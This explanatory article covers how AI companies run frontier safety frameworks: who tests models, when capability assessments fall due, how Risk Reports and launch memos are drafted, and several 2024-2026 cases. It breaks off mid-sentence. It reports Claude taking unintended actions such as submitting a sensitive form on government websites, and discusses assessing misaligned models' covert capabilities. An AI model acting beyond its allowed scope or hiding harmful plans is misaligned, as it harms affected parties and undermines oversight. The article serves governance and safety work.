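# Program management of frontier safety frameworks and model launch reviews

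## What a frontier safety framework is and what its program managers do

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's policy on how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what protections it will put in place if a model turns out to be dangerous. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has the Frontier Safety Framework. These frameworks cover very large harms, such as a biological attack carried out with a model's help, a cyberattack on infrastructure, or an AI system that sabotages the work of the company running it. Bias, bad advice and other everyday failures mostly come under separate rules.

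Under such a policy, someone has to schedule the tests, collect the results, check that the protections exist, present the evidence to the people who can approve a release, and publish what the company promised to. AI companies hire program managers and governance staff to do this. They coordinate the process, while other people make the launch decision.

### One risk, from test to decision

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger protections. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8, 2026, a model crosses one such threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it to catastrophic effect.

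Testers need a way to tell whether a model has reached that point. One method is the uplift trial, which measures how much better novices do at a task with the model's help than without it. Anthropic ran such trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models. Anthropic also measured how much of the process of acquiring a pathogen the model could automate, and how well it scored on LAB-Bench, a public biology benchmark. Any test requires elicitation, a real effort to draw out the model's full ability, because a weak attempt can make a dangerous model look harmless. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its policy page that some of its 2024 evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step.

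A test score alone cannot establish that a model has crossed a threshold. The threshold describes what people could do in the world, while the tests measure performance on stand-in tasks, so experts have to argue from the test results to a conclusion about the threshold. Anthropic concedes in the RSP that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

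If the experts conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, Anthropic plans safeguards. These include classifiers (separate AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers), limits on who can use the model with the classifiers relaxed, and security controls. Anthropic also pays outsiders to look for ways around the classifiers and monitors for new workarounds. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is responsible for implementing the policy, then judge whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment.

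Other companies set their thresholds differently. The version of OpenAI's framework that METR compared in December 2025 has two levels. A model at the High level in biology gives novices meaningful help toward a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could have done with the tools of 2021. OpenAI commits not to release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model at the Critical level could, for instance, let an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. At this level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and has separate sets of them for misuse, for automated AI research and for misaligned models. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared, nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a deployment, and seven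 included an intention to elicit a model's full ability in testing.

### Where the frameworks came from

METR introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy in September of that year. OpenAI released the first version of its Preparedness Framework a few months later, and Google DeepMind (2024) announced its Frontier Safety Framework on May 17, 2024. That month, at the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published policies, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

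Anthropic (2026) still described the RSP as voluntary when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and it handles legal requirements in separate documents. Before the rewrite, Anthropic had committed to bring its own models' risks down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates the measures it expects to carry out regardless of other companies from a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry and will not promise to follow alone. It argues that a careful developer that pauses while others race ahead may leave the world less safe. The research organization GovAI had mixed views of the change. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not keep, but worried that other developers would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

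The rewrite makes commitments harder for the coordinator to track. The RSP now includes firm procedural commitments, such as a Risk Report (an account of the danger from all Anthropic's relevant models) every three to six months. It also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. The policy contains industry recommendations too, so a coordinator has to know which kind of statement each line is before asking anyone whether they have met it.

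### Who does what

A framework depends on four groups of people. One group, the testers, finds out what a model can do. At Anthropic, testers include the Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests AI systems for their implications in areas such as cybersecurity and national security. Google DeepMind has advertised a similar job designing and validating this kind of testing (*Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment*).

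Policy owners are responsible for the framework's text, including which risks it covers, where it sets thresholds and how to interpret ambiguous sentences. Google advertised such a role as *Research Scientist, FSF Risk Modeling and Governance, DeepMind* (FSF is the Frontier Safety Framework). At Anthropic, the chief executive and the RSO propose changes, and the Board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), an oversight body separate from management.

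Coordinators know which obligations each model has triggered, who is working on them and what is late. They do not run the tests, but they must understand a test report well enough to ask good questions. If they find that the testers used an early version of the model, they cannot rule the results invalid, but they take the problem to the testers and the policy owner and make sure somebody answers before the launch meeting.

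Decision-makers approve, delay or refuse launches. At Anthropic, they are mainly the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). At OpenAI, leadership decides with advice from the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), staff who review the evidence under the Preparedness Framework.

One person can belong to several of these groups. Anthropic's RSO, for example, proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, oversees its implementation and approves deployment decisions. The RSO is therefore both a policy owner and a decision-maker, and is also responsible for the coordinating work.

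### The jobs in the companies' own adverts

Job adverts publicly describe the coordinating work in detail. They show what companies want from a hire rather than what staff do each day, and recruiters have reason to make a post sound central. Still, an advert for someone to build a tracking system is decent evidence that the company thinks it needs one.

The clearest case is Anthropic's *Program Manager, Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, because the job covers only one framework. The program manager keeps a single up-to-date view of every model and the obligations it triggers under the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). They manage each Risk Report from testing through review to publication. Before each launch, they gather the security and safeguards teams' reviews and confirm that the model meets the policy's standard, early enough to fix any gaps. They own the commitments tracker,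 the internal record of the company's promises and its progress on them. When Anthropic changes the policy, they take the new text through internal review, Board approval and public posting. They also represent the RSP in launch meetings and in reviews of the system card, the public document on a model's tests and safety findings, and bring in the policy's owners for decisions.

Some of these duties involve more work than they appear to. Anthropic put five versions of the RSP into effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026, and its rules require the Board to approve each change. The documents also change names. The advert lists Capability Reports, which Anthropic introduced in its 2024 policy, among the program manager's duties, but the current policy sets out a procedure only for Risk Reports.

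Part of the tracker is public. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building, by January 1, 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's protections) that would match or beat all the participants in its bug bounty program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as completed on October 6, 2026 and removed from the Roadmap on October 19. For an entry like that, someone has to know the date, obtain the evidence and get the page changed.

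In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP and found small failures, including finishing its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It judged the risk minimal but concluded that it needed to improve its process for tracking compliance.

OpenAI spreads similar work over several roles. The one closest to product launches is *Program Manager, Safety*, in the Safety Systems team. The program manager tracks risk tables, which list each known risk of a launch with its protection, owner and status. They follow the protections, monitoring plans and decision points from early scoping to the review after launch. They also run incident management, and they are supposed to use the lessons of past launches to improve automated safeguards and review processes, which is easy to neglect because the next launch is usually already under way.

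OpenAI's *Research Program Manager, Governance* is more involved in the decision itself. This person prepares materials for governance bodies and senior leaders, and works with the chairs of those bodies to frame the questions. OpenAI also expects them to exercise judgement by testing assumptions, finding conflicting evidence and developing recommendations. Framing the questions and drafting the recommendations gives them some influence on the decision, even without a vote. Afterwards, they turn the decision into work with named owners, milestones and clear criteria for completion. OpenAI wants records of the reasoning, conditions, exceptions and open questions.

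A third advert, OpenAI's *Technical Program Manager, AI Safety & Safeguards*, is about getting protections built. It covers several openings, with duties ranging from classifiers and abuse detection to human review of suspicious activity. The managers coordinate readiness for sensitive deployments, including how staff escalate problems. OpenAI also asks them to balance reducing risk against the model's usefulness, the difficulty of building the protections, speed and scale.

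This work overlaps somewhat with that of OpenAI's *Technical Program Manager, Strategic Initiatives*, who manages pre-launch safety reviews and keeps a list of existing and planned protections for every major deployment. They share launch calendars and key safety practices with Microsoft, OpenAI's partner. They also plan the team's computing budget and oversee the quality of data collected from human workers, so a safety program manager's job can include much besides launch reviews.

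At Google DeepMind, launch work and framework work appear in different adverts. *Technical Program Manager, AI Safety Launch*, which closed in October 2025, described a job adjusting launch plans quickly so that products met all evaluations and requirements, and winning agreement across teams "without relying on direct authority". *Senior Technical Program Manager, AI Safety*, open until March 2026, combined executive reviews and coordination with release teams with delivering safety training data. Neither advert mentions the Frontier Safety Framework. The manager in *Governance Manager, Frontier AI Safety and Policy, DeepMind* deals with standards bodies and government testers, and translates emerging standards into launch and compliance practices.

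The other large developers have rough equivalents. Microsoft's *Technical Program Manager* (2026), a job in its Responsible AI team, involves running governance processes and also developing policies and evaluations, work that Anthropic and OpenAI give partly to other people. Meta advertised for a *Program Manager, MSL Safety & Preparedness* (2026) in Meta Superintelligence Labs, its division for advanced AI, to build and manage safety frameworks and oversee risk assessment programs. The job may reflect a new reporting duty, since Meta had said in April 2026 that it would publish reports explaining its deployment decisions. The nearest match at Amazon is a product policy job, *Principal Product Manager-Technical, Responsible AI Product Policy*. It makes one person responsible for developing, implementing and enforcing the policies that uphold the company's framework, so the policy owner also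 does much of the coordinating.

### One launch from planning to review

Suppose a company is training a model that it expects to be much better at biology than its last one. The sequence below combines the duties in the Anthropic and OpenAI job adverts with the rules of the RSP, though in a real launch several of the steps run at once.

1. Planning: The coordinator adds the model to the master list, works out which obligations it triggers and opens a risk table. Biological misuse gets a line, with a named owner.
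2. Testing: The testers run the biology evaluations. The coordinator fits the tests into the launch calendar, chases the results and writes down anything the testers had to leave out.
3. Protections: Engineers adapt the classifiers, and red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) try to get past them. The coordinator compares progress with the standard that the framework requires and reports a shortfall while there is still time to fix it.
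4. Documents: The coordinator collects the test results, the security and safeguards reviews and the draft system card, and condenses the open questions into a short memo.
5. Decision: The decision-makers approve the release, delay it or refuse it. The coordinator records what they decided and why, with any conditions or exceptions.
6. Release: The company publishes the system card. The coordinator confirms that the monitoring plan is running and that the relevant teams have met the conditions.
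7. Post-launch review: Staff examine incidents and weak points. The coordinator gives each follow-up task an owner and a date, and carries the lessons into the plan for the next model.

Problems continue to surface long after a launch review. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. Such work needs someone to gather the cases, track the notifications and publish a report, regardless of the launch schedule.

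Anthropic issues a system card with each model release, but it publishes Risk Reports on a separate schedule. Each Risk Report covers every publicly deployed model, and some internal ones, as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the chapter on misaligned models alone takes up more than sixty pages. Anthropic also promises in the RSP either to keep its practice in line with the protections described in its Risk Reports or to track and report the differences. So when engineers replace a classifier for a new model, the coordinator has to check both the new system card and the last Risk Report, which may no longer match what the company does.

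## Scheduling capability assessments

A capability assessment combines tests with expert judgement to decide whether a model has a specified dangerous capability. To schedule one, a coordinator needs to know what triggers it. Companies have used four triggers: a new model, a jump in capability, the passage of a set period, and internal use of a model before its external release.

### What makes an assessment due

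The earliest frameworks scheduled assessments mostly by numerical thresholds. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic had to assess a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. In Anthropic's example, tripling both computing power and algorithmic efficiency increases it ninefold. Google DeepMind aimed in May 2024 to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training of a base model. OpenAI planned in late 2023 to test at every doubling.

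A coordinator can use the growth rate of effective compute to forecast when a compute trigger will be reached. If effective compute grows ninefold in a year, it grows fourfold in about seven and a half months. If the pace of progress doubles, which Anthropic calculates as 81-fold growth in a year, fourfold growth takes less than four months. Assessments triggered by compute growth therefore become more frequent as progress speeds up, while those scheduled by calendar do not.

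OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted triggers that depend more on judgement. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, as well as internal-only agents that substantially advance the capability frontier. A big change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as publishing its weights, can also trigger an assessment. In the September 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind committed to a risk assessment at the first external release of a new frontier model, and again for later versions with meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance. It also extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach its advanced thresholds for automating AI research.

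Under rules like these, someone has to judge whether an update is significant to determine whether full tests are due. The coordinator therefore needs some quick early tests that use few resources, and a person with the authority to interpret the results.

### Anthropic's missed deadline in 2024

Anthropic found its fixed interval hard to keep. In its October 2024 review, it reported that its tests were three days late and that testers had left out some elicitation techniques, including best-of-N, in which they draw many answers from a model and keep the best one. It also reported that the evaluations in one domain did not establish the safety buffer it had promised. Testers had also replaced the placeholder tasks for measuring autonomy without amending the policy, which was unclear about whether they had to.

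The buffer was a sixfold increase in effective compute between the point where tests raise an alarm and the point where a model becomes dangerous. Testing at every fourfold increase should therefore catch a model before it becomes dangerous. But nobody could reliably predict what a model could do after a sixfold increase, so Anthropic relied on observed trends and rough predictions.

Anthropic was assessing its own work when it judged that the shortfalls posed minimal risk. The late tests and the weak elicitation had a common cause, since the teams used the three extra days to improve their elicitation. Anthropic concluded that the three-month cycle led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. In version 2.0 of the RSP, it kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the interval to six months of accumulated improvements made after a model's main training. It also replaced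 the fixed buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling would affect the results.

The longer interval gave testers more time but let models change more between tests. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it triples in six months, well within a sixfold buffer. If it grows ninefold in six months, a company that tests only on a fixed schedule could exceed the buffer without noticing.

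Test dates mattered a lot under the early versions of Anthropic's framework because, as GovAI explains, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The February 2026 rewrite dropped both that commitment and the fixed testing interval. Anthropic now has to schedule testing around its deadlines for publishing its risk analysis.

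### The current timing rules

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's RSP was still the latest in early December. Risk Reports are due every three to six months. Each one describes Anthropic's models up to a coverage date, which can be no more than 30 days before publication.

Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover its public models. They must also cover any model that was in internal use on the coverage date if Anthropic has judged, by the time of publication, that it poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models in an earlier Risk Report. Anthropic can include developments after the coverage date but does not promise to cover them completely.

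Anthropic introduced the coverage date in version 3.4 so that teams would not have to incorporate very recent changes on short notice. Its earlier experience suggests that 30 days is still tight. For a pilot report on risk in summer 2025, Anthropic finished the main draft on August 20, then revised it after reviews by an internal stress-testing team and METR. It published the report on October 28, 69 days after finishing the main draft.

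Two events require Anthropic to publish an analysis of a single model between Risk Reports. The first is the public release of a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analyzed in public. The second is a finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any it has analyzed, in which case it has 30 days to publish. The 30 days start from the finding rather than from the start of internal use, so a late finding postpones the deadline. A coordinator can limit the delay by setting a date for this judgement as soon as internal use begins.

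Anthropic published an analysis of this kind for Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, six weeks after RSP 3.0 took effect.

From February to October 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap included a goal of auditing the alignment of any significantly more capable model before public release. For internal models that posed notable new risks, the audit could follow within "a reasonable period of time". Anthropic said the RSO could, and usually would, allow temporary internal use before the audit was complete. It warned that interpretability work, which examines a model's internal workings, might take longer than the time available before a release. Anthropic retired the goal on October 19 while it reconsidered which alignment goals would be most effective.

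### The August 2026 Risk Report as a worked schedule

The August 2026 Risk Report was the first under the coverage-date rule, which had taken effect a week before the report's coverage date. Anthropic published the report on August 14 and covered the period to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had issued the first Risk Report in February under RSP 3.0, which took effect on February 24. Counting the six months from that day gives August 24.

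| Limit | Last permitted day | Day of publication | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days after the July 15 coverage date | August 14 | August 14 | None |
| Six months after February 24 | August 24 | August 14 | 10 days |

Anthropic could not have used the ten days freely. If an executive had asked for another week of review, Anthropic could still have met the six-month limit by publishing on August 21, but it would have had to move the coverage date to July 22. Staff would then have had to check another week of deployments, safeguards and incidents, and the drafters would have had to revise their analysis if anything important had changed.

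The window for the next Risk Report opened on November 14, 2026 and closes on Sunday, February 14, 2027, so a cautious coordinator would plan for Friday, February 12. The coverage date could then be no earlier than January 13. The experts should have a nearly complete draft by that day, because the remaining 30 days are needed for final tests, internal criticism, redactions, and approval by the chief executive and the RSO. Much of the drafting would fall over the year-end holidays.

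Outside review can tighten this schedule. Anthropic must arrange a full external review when a Risk Report is heavily redacted and covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research. It sends reviewers the document within a week of giving it to the Board and the LTBT, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. It hopes eventually to complete the outside review before the Board and the LTBT begin theirs. A 30-day review would then take up the whole period between the coverage date and publication, unless the reviewers worked from a draft written before the coverage date.

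The outside reviews of the August document came much later. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's assessment of that chapter, appeared on October 20, 67 days after Anthropic published the document. METR's review of the chapter on automated research followed on November 5, 83 days after publication. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, the LTBT had not requested an external review, so the 30-day target apparently did not apply. Mowshowitz also thought that a month between the coverage date and publication had become a long time, though it would have seemed fine a year earlier.

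### Why the dates move

A model keeps changing while people test it, so the checkpoint (a snapshot saved during training) that developers release may be more capable than the one the testers had. Mowshowitz points out this problem in the review Anthropic did before using Model 2, an unreleased model, internally. The review was much shorter than a full assessment and consisted mostly of discussions among senior staff. Most or all of the evidence in such an early review comes from older checkpoints. As a precaution, Anthropic first used the model only in places with better controls.

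A coordinator can reduce the problem by running the slow tests on an early checkpoint and repeating the quick ones on the final model. The testers should agree beforehand how large a difference in the quick results would make them rerun the slow tests. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates many exploratory models that it does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Nobody can fully assess every one of them, so the testers also need a list of which models matter.

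Elicitation also takes time, especially when it depends on scarce people. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare specialists needed to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, agreed, although the reviewers suspected weak elicitation in one of the automated tests. It also found that the conclusion depended too heavily on slow, subjective evaluations by a few human experts. If one of those experts is away for two weeks, more computing power cannot make up the delay.

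Outside testers set their own schedules. METR chose a window of February 16 to March 16 for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the danger from AI agents inside companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Before such work can begin, the parties have to agree on what the testers may see and what the company may redact, and these terms vary greatly. For their October review, Jurkovic and colleagues saw only Anthropic's internal Risk Report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it made no redactions. For its November work, METR received extensive non-public data. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, reports that the company has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. This should shorten the wait for access, though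 the outsiders will still need time to learn the company's systems.

Capability tests sometimes have to stop. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had resumed its internal cyber evaluations with new safety measures. It had also paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and a few remained closed until staff could review them by hand. An interruption like that can take a month out of a testing plan through no fault of the people running it.

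Launch dates also move, occasionally because of test results. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) recounts that Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5 from general release until it had stronger safeguards, after evaluations found a large advance in offensive cyber ability. On November 30, the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A delay gives testers more time but also makes finished tests older. If engineers keep training the model in the meantime, the coordinator has to ask which results still describe it.

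### The dispute over shorter testing at OpenAI

Companies can also choose to shorten testing. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. According to people familiar with the work, some testers had less than a week to examine its o3 model before the planned release, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said some of that model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation, and was confident in its methods.

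Both accounts agree that testing had become shorter but differ on whether it had become worse, which depends on the kind of test. Automation can save a lot of time when testers know exactly what they are looking for. Anthropic compared its automated system for finding jailbreaks with the people in its bug bounty program, using eight questions and three generations of biological-weapons classifiers. Anthropic reports that the system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

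That was a company's test of its own system, and it measured attacks on safeguards, not a model's dangerous abilities. Automation helps less with an uplift trial, in which people learn and carry out a task at human speed. It is also less reliable for discovering an ability that no one has thought to test for, which concerned the person who had worked on GPT-4. A coordinator who hears that automation will halve the testing time should ask which tests it will replace. The time saved on those tests could go to the others.

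### When the tests stop measuring

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that a better model can hardly score higher. A coordinator can still run it on schedule, but the score no longer helps anyone judge how near the model is to a threshold.

In 2026 this happened with automated AI research. On February 10, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but conceded that ruling it out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic's February Risk Report rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. By April, Claude Mythos Preview had saturated the company's test suite, and Anthropic was less confident in its judgement on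 that model than on any earlier one, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card. In August, Anthropic reported that its most concrete task-based tests were saturating and again lowered its confidence, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

Anthropic built a harder test, CoBench, from 449 problems that its researchers had met in their work, leaving out those that Mythos Preview could reliably solve. A model has to find the root cause of each problem. Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic estimates that a system able to replace its technical staff would score at least 85%, according to the Yicai reporter 吕 (2026) in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*.

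The 85% mark is an estimate of how an AI that does not yet exist would perform. Anthropic also used its own version of an index that combines many benchmarks. On that index, Mythos 5 scores above Mythos Preview, the reverse of their order on CoBench, and Model 2 is only about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, with a wide margin of error. So a coordinator could have both tests finished on time and still have no agreed account of how large the latest jump in capability was.

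The threshold is also difficult to test directly. One way for Anthropic to meet it is to observe or expect AI progress at twice the rate it would see without major contributions from AI. Much of the doubling must plausibly come from automation, and the trend must point toward further acceleration. Staff have to estimate the speedup because nobody can observe the rate of progress without AI's contributions.

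Anthropic changed the definition during testing. On July 8, a week before the coverage date, it clarified that it would not treat the threshold as crossed if progress were steady or slowing, even if AI had made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. It said the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and that this has been hard to define. Mowshowitz argues that companies should need much stronger reasons to change a rule when a decision under it is pending.

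Outside experts with extensive access could not settle the matter. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which Anthropic treats as an early warning. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined much more internal evidence and found that a lot of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers outside the company cannot easily judge the disagreement.

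On November 10, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had said that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

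With thresholds like this, the coordinator has to schedule the expert judgement as well as the tests. The experts need a cut-off date for evidence, time to interview researchers about how much AI is helping them, and a meeting early enough to leave time for disagreement. They also need to start building the next test before the current one saturates, because collecting 449 real research problems takes time.

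The deadline itself can be a matter of judgement. If the November 10 determination had concerned a model in internal use that was significantly riskier than any Anthropic had analyzed in public, the company would have had until December 10 to publish an analysis. But it concerned future models, so the 30-day rule did not clearly apply. The RSO would have to decide whether it did, and a coordinator would want that decision in writing before December 10.

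## Preparing the documents for a launch decision

The people who approve a launch read documents about the tests and rarely see the tests themselves. A coordinator has to get those documents written in time and make sure that the testers' doubts still appear in the final, shortest one that an executive reads.

### Which document is for whom

| Document | Main readers | What they use it to find out |
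|---|---|---|
| Risk table | The launch team | Which known risks still lack a working protection, and who has to fix that |
| Capabilities Report (OpenAI) | The Safety Advisory Group | Whether the model has reached a capability threshold |
| Safeguards Report (OpenAI) | The Safety Advisory Group | Whether the protections are strong enough for the planned release |
| System card | Customers, researchers and the public | What testers found in one model |
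| Risk Report (Anthropic) | Executives, the Board, the LTBT, staff and the public | How much danger the company's models pose together, given its protections |
| Decision memo | The executives who decide | What is still uncertain and what the choices are |

The launch team works from the risk table, which can change every day. For example, the row for biological misuse might list the safeguards lead as the owner, the classifiers as the protection and "one workaround found, retest on Thursday" as the status. A status of "in progress" would give the team almost no information.

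OpenAI divides the evidence for its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) between two documents. Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, staff put the test results and any other evidence of what the model can do into a Capabilities Report. The SAG can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, that it has not, or that deeper research is needed first. For a model that has crossed one, staff also write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, the protections against each and the evidence that those protections work, and they estimate the remaining risk. They also have to state the limits of their information.

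The two documents can go out of date separately. If the product team decides late in the process to offer the model through a new channel, the ways people could misuse it may change even though its abilities haven't. The coordinator then has to send the Safeguards Report back to its writers.

A system card covers one model. Anthropic's Risk Reports share a lot of material with its system cards, but Anthropic explained in the first report, in February 2026, that they also assess protections, cover all the company's models, including those it uses only internally, and rate each risk overall. The ratings in that report ran from "very low" for automated research to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for novel chemical and biological weapons. A system card can show that a model knows a lot of biology, but readers need the Risk Report to judge whether that knowledge is dangerous once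 the classifiers and security controls are in place.

The RSP's procedures have the chief executive and the RSO review the Risk Report itself, and do not mention a decision memo. But the August 2026 report ran to 186 pages, and executives reading a report that long need a short account of what is still in dispute.

### What goes into a Risk Report

Anthropic sets out the required contents in version 3.4 of the RSP, and a coordinator can turn the list into requests to particular teams:

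- Facts: how the company chose which threats to assess, the evidence on each model's abilities and behavior, and the protections in place on the coverage date, with their effectiveness.
- Analysis: the risk left over from each threat after the protections, whether any model has crossed a threshold, an overall rating, and an explanation of whether the benefits justify the risks.
- Past decisions: cases where practice differed from the last Risk Report, decisions to use new models internally between reports, and missed goals from the Frontier Safety Roadmap.
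- Competitors: a comparison with rival companies and an account of what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic owes this part only if it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and defends going ahead partly because its own models add little to it.

The material on past decisions is probably the hardest to collect. Testers already produce test results, but an engineer who turned off a filter for two weeks in May may have left no record that a drafter can find in July. The coordinator has to record such changes as they happen.

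In 2025, Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which are classifiers and other safeguards meant to stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. Staff wrote a report on the safeguards to show the Board and the public why the company believed it met its own standard. Holden Karnofsky, who advised the RSO, worked on the report and found the exercise helpful. The information had been scattered across the company, and collecting it in one place showed staff their biggest weaknesses and which parts of their argument mattered most.

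The report also affected later decisions. Colleagues discussing whether to exempt someone from the classifiers, or change how the classifiers worked, often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. Karnofsky liked this because it discouraged changes that would raise the risk but didn't forbid any particular one.

He is not a neutral witness, since he later led the rewrite of the RSP that made such documents regular. The exercise also missed a large gap. According to The Next Web, the biological-weapons classifiers did not run on traffic from Anthropic's outside contractors from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. Staff who document only the protections they know of will not find a route that has none. It is safer to list every route through which people can use a model and ask the owner of each one which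 protections run there.

### Drafting, challenge and disagreement

Under the RSP, Anthropic's subject experts assess the risks and write the draft. They understand the evidence best, but they are often judging their own work, so staff ask for comprehensive feedback within the company on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Staff usually consult trusted outsiders too. The drafters can use the feedback to improve the text, and the feedback itself goes to the chief executive and the RSO with the final version, and later to the Board and the LTBT. A critic who fails to persuade the drafters may therefore still persuade the people above them.

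Critics need a draft that lets them dispute specific claims. In its August chapter on misaligned models, Anthropic divided its argument into eight numbered claims and put the limitations in a separate section. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to carry out harmful plans without anyone noticing. As Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if this one were false, so a reviewer with only a day could start there.

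The experts may still disagree, often because the results conflict. In August, for example, Model 2 gained a lot on one test of research ability and very little on a broader index. The coordinator can ask each side to write down which result it trusts and what evidence would change its mind. Both answers can then go to the decision-makers, who would not see the conflict if the two results were averaged.

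Anthropic had a dispute of this kind over its rating for misaligned models. Senior people argued both for and against raising it, The Next Web reports. The company raised the rating from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents had left it less certain, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Mowshowitz agreed with the higher rating, but he pointed out that one of the eight claims already rated a single component, the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, as "low", so the overall rating could not be any lower. A coordinator with no technical training could catch this kind of inconsistency by checking each overall rating against its parts.

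Mowshowitz also complained that Anthropic concedes some of his objections in the body of the document and then leaves its conclusions unchanged. This can easily happen when different people write the limitations and the summary. Before approval, somebody should compare the two and check how each admitted weakness affected the rating. A weakness may reasonably leave the rating unchanged, but the drafters should explain why.

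### How a finding becomes a paragraph

In an invented example, a company tests Model K in an uplift trial, using a harmless laboratory task as a stand-in for weapons work. Nine of the 20 novices who use the model finish the task, compared with 5 of the 20 who have only internet search. The success rates are 45% and 25%, so the estimated uplift is 20 percentage points. Before the trial, the testers had agreed to treat an uplift of 30 points as a sign that the model had crossed the threshold.

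With only 20 people per group, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is the square root of (0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 20) + (0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 20), or about 15 points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far on either side of the observed 20-point gain, from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 49. The trial is therefore consistent both with a model that gives no help and with one well past the alarm level.

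A hurried writer might put this in the memo:

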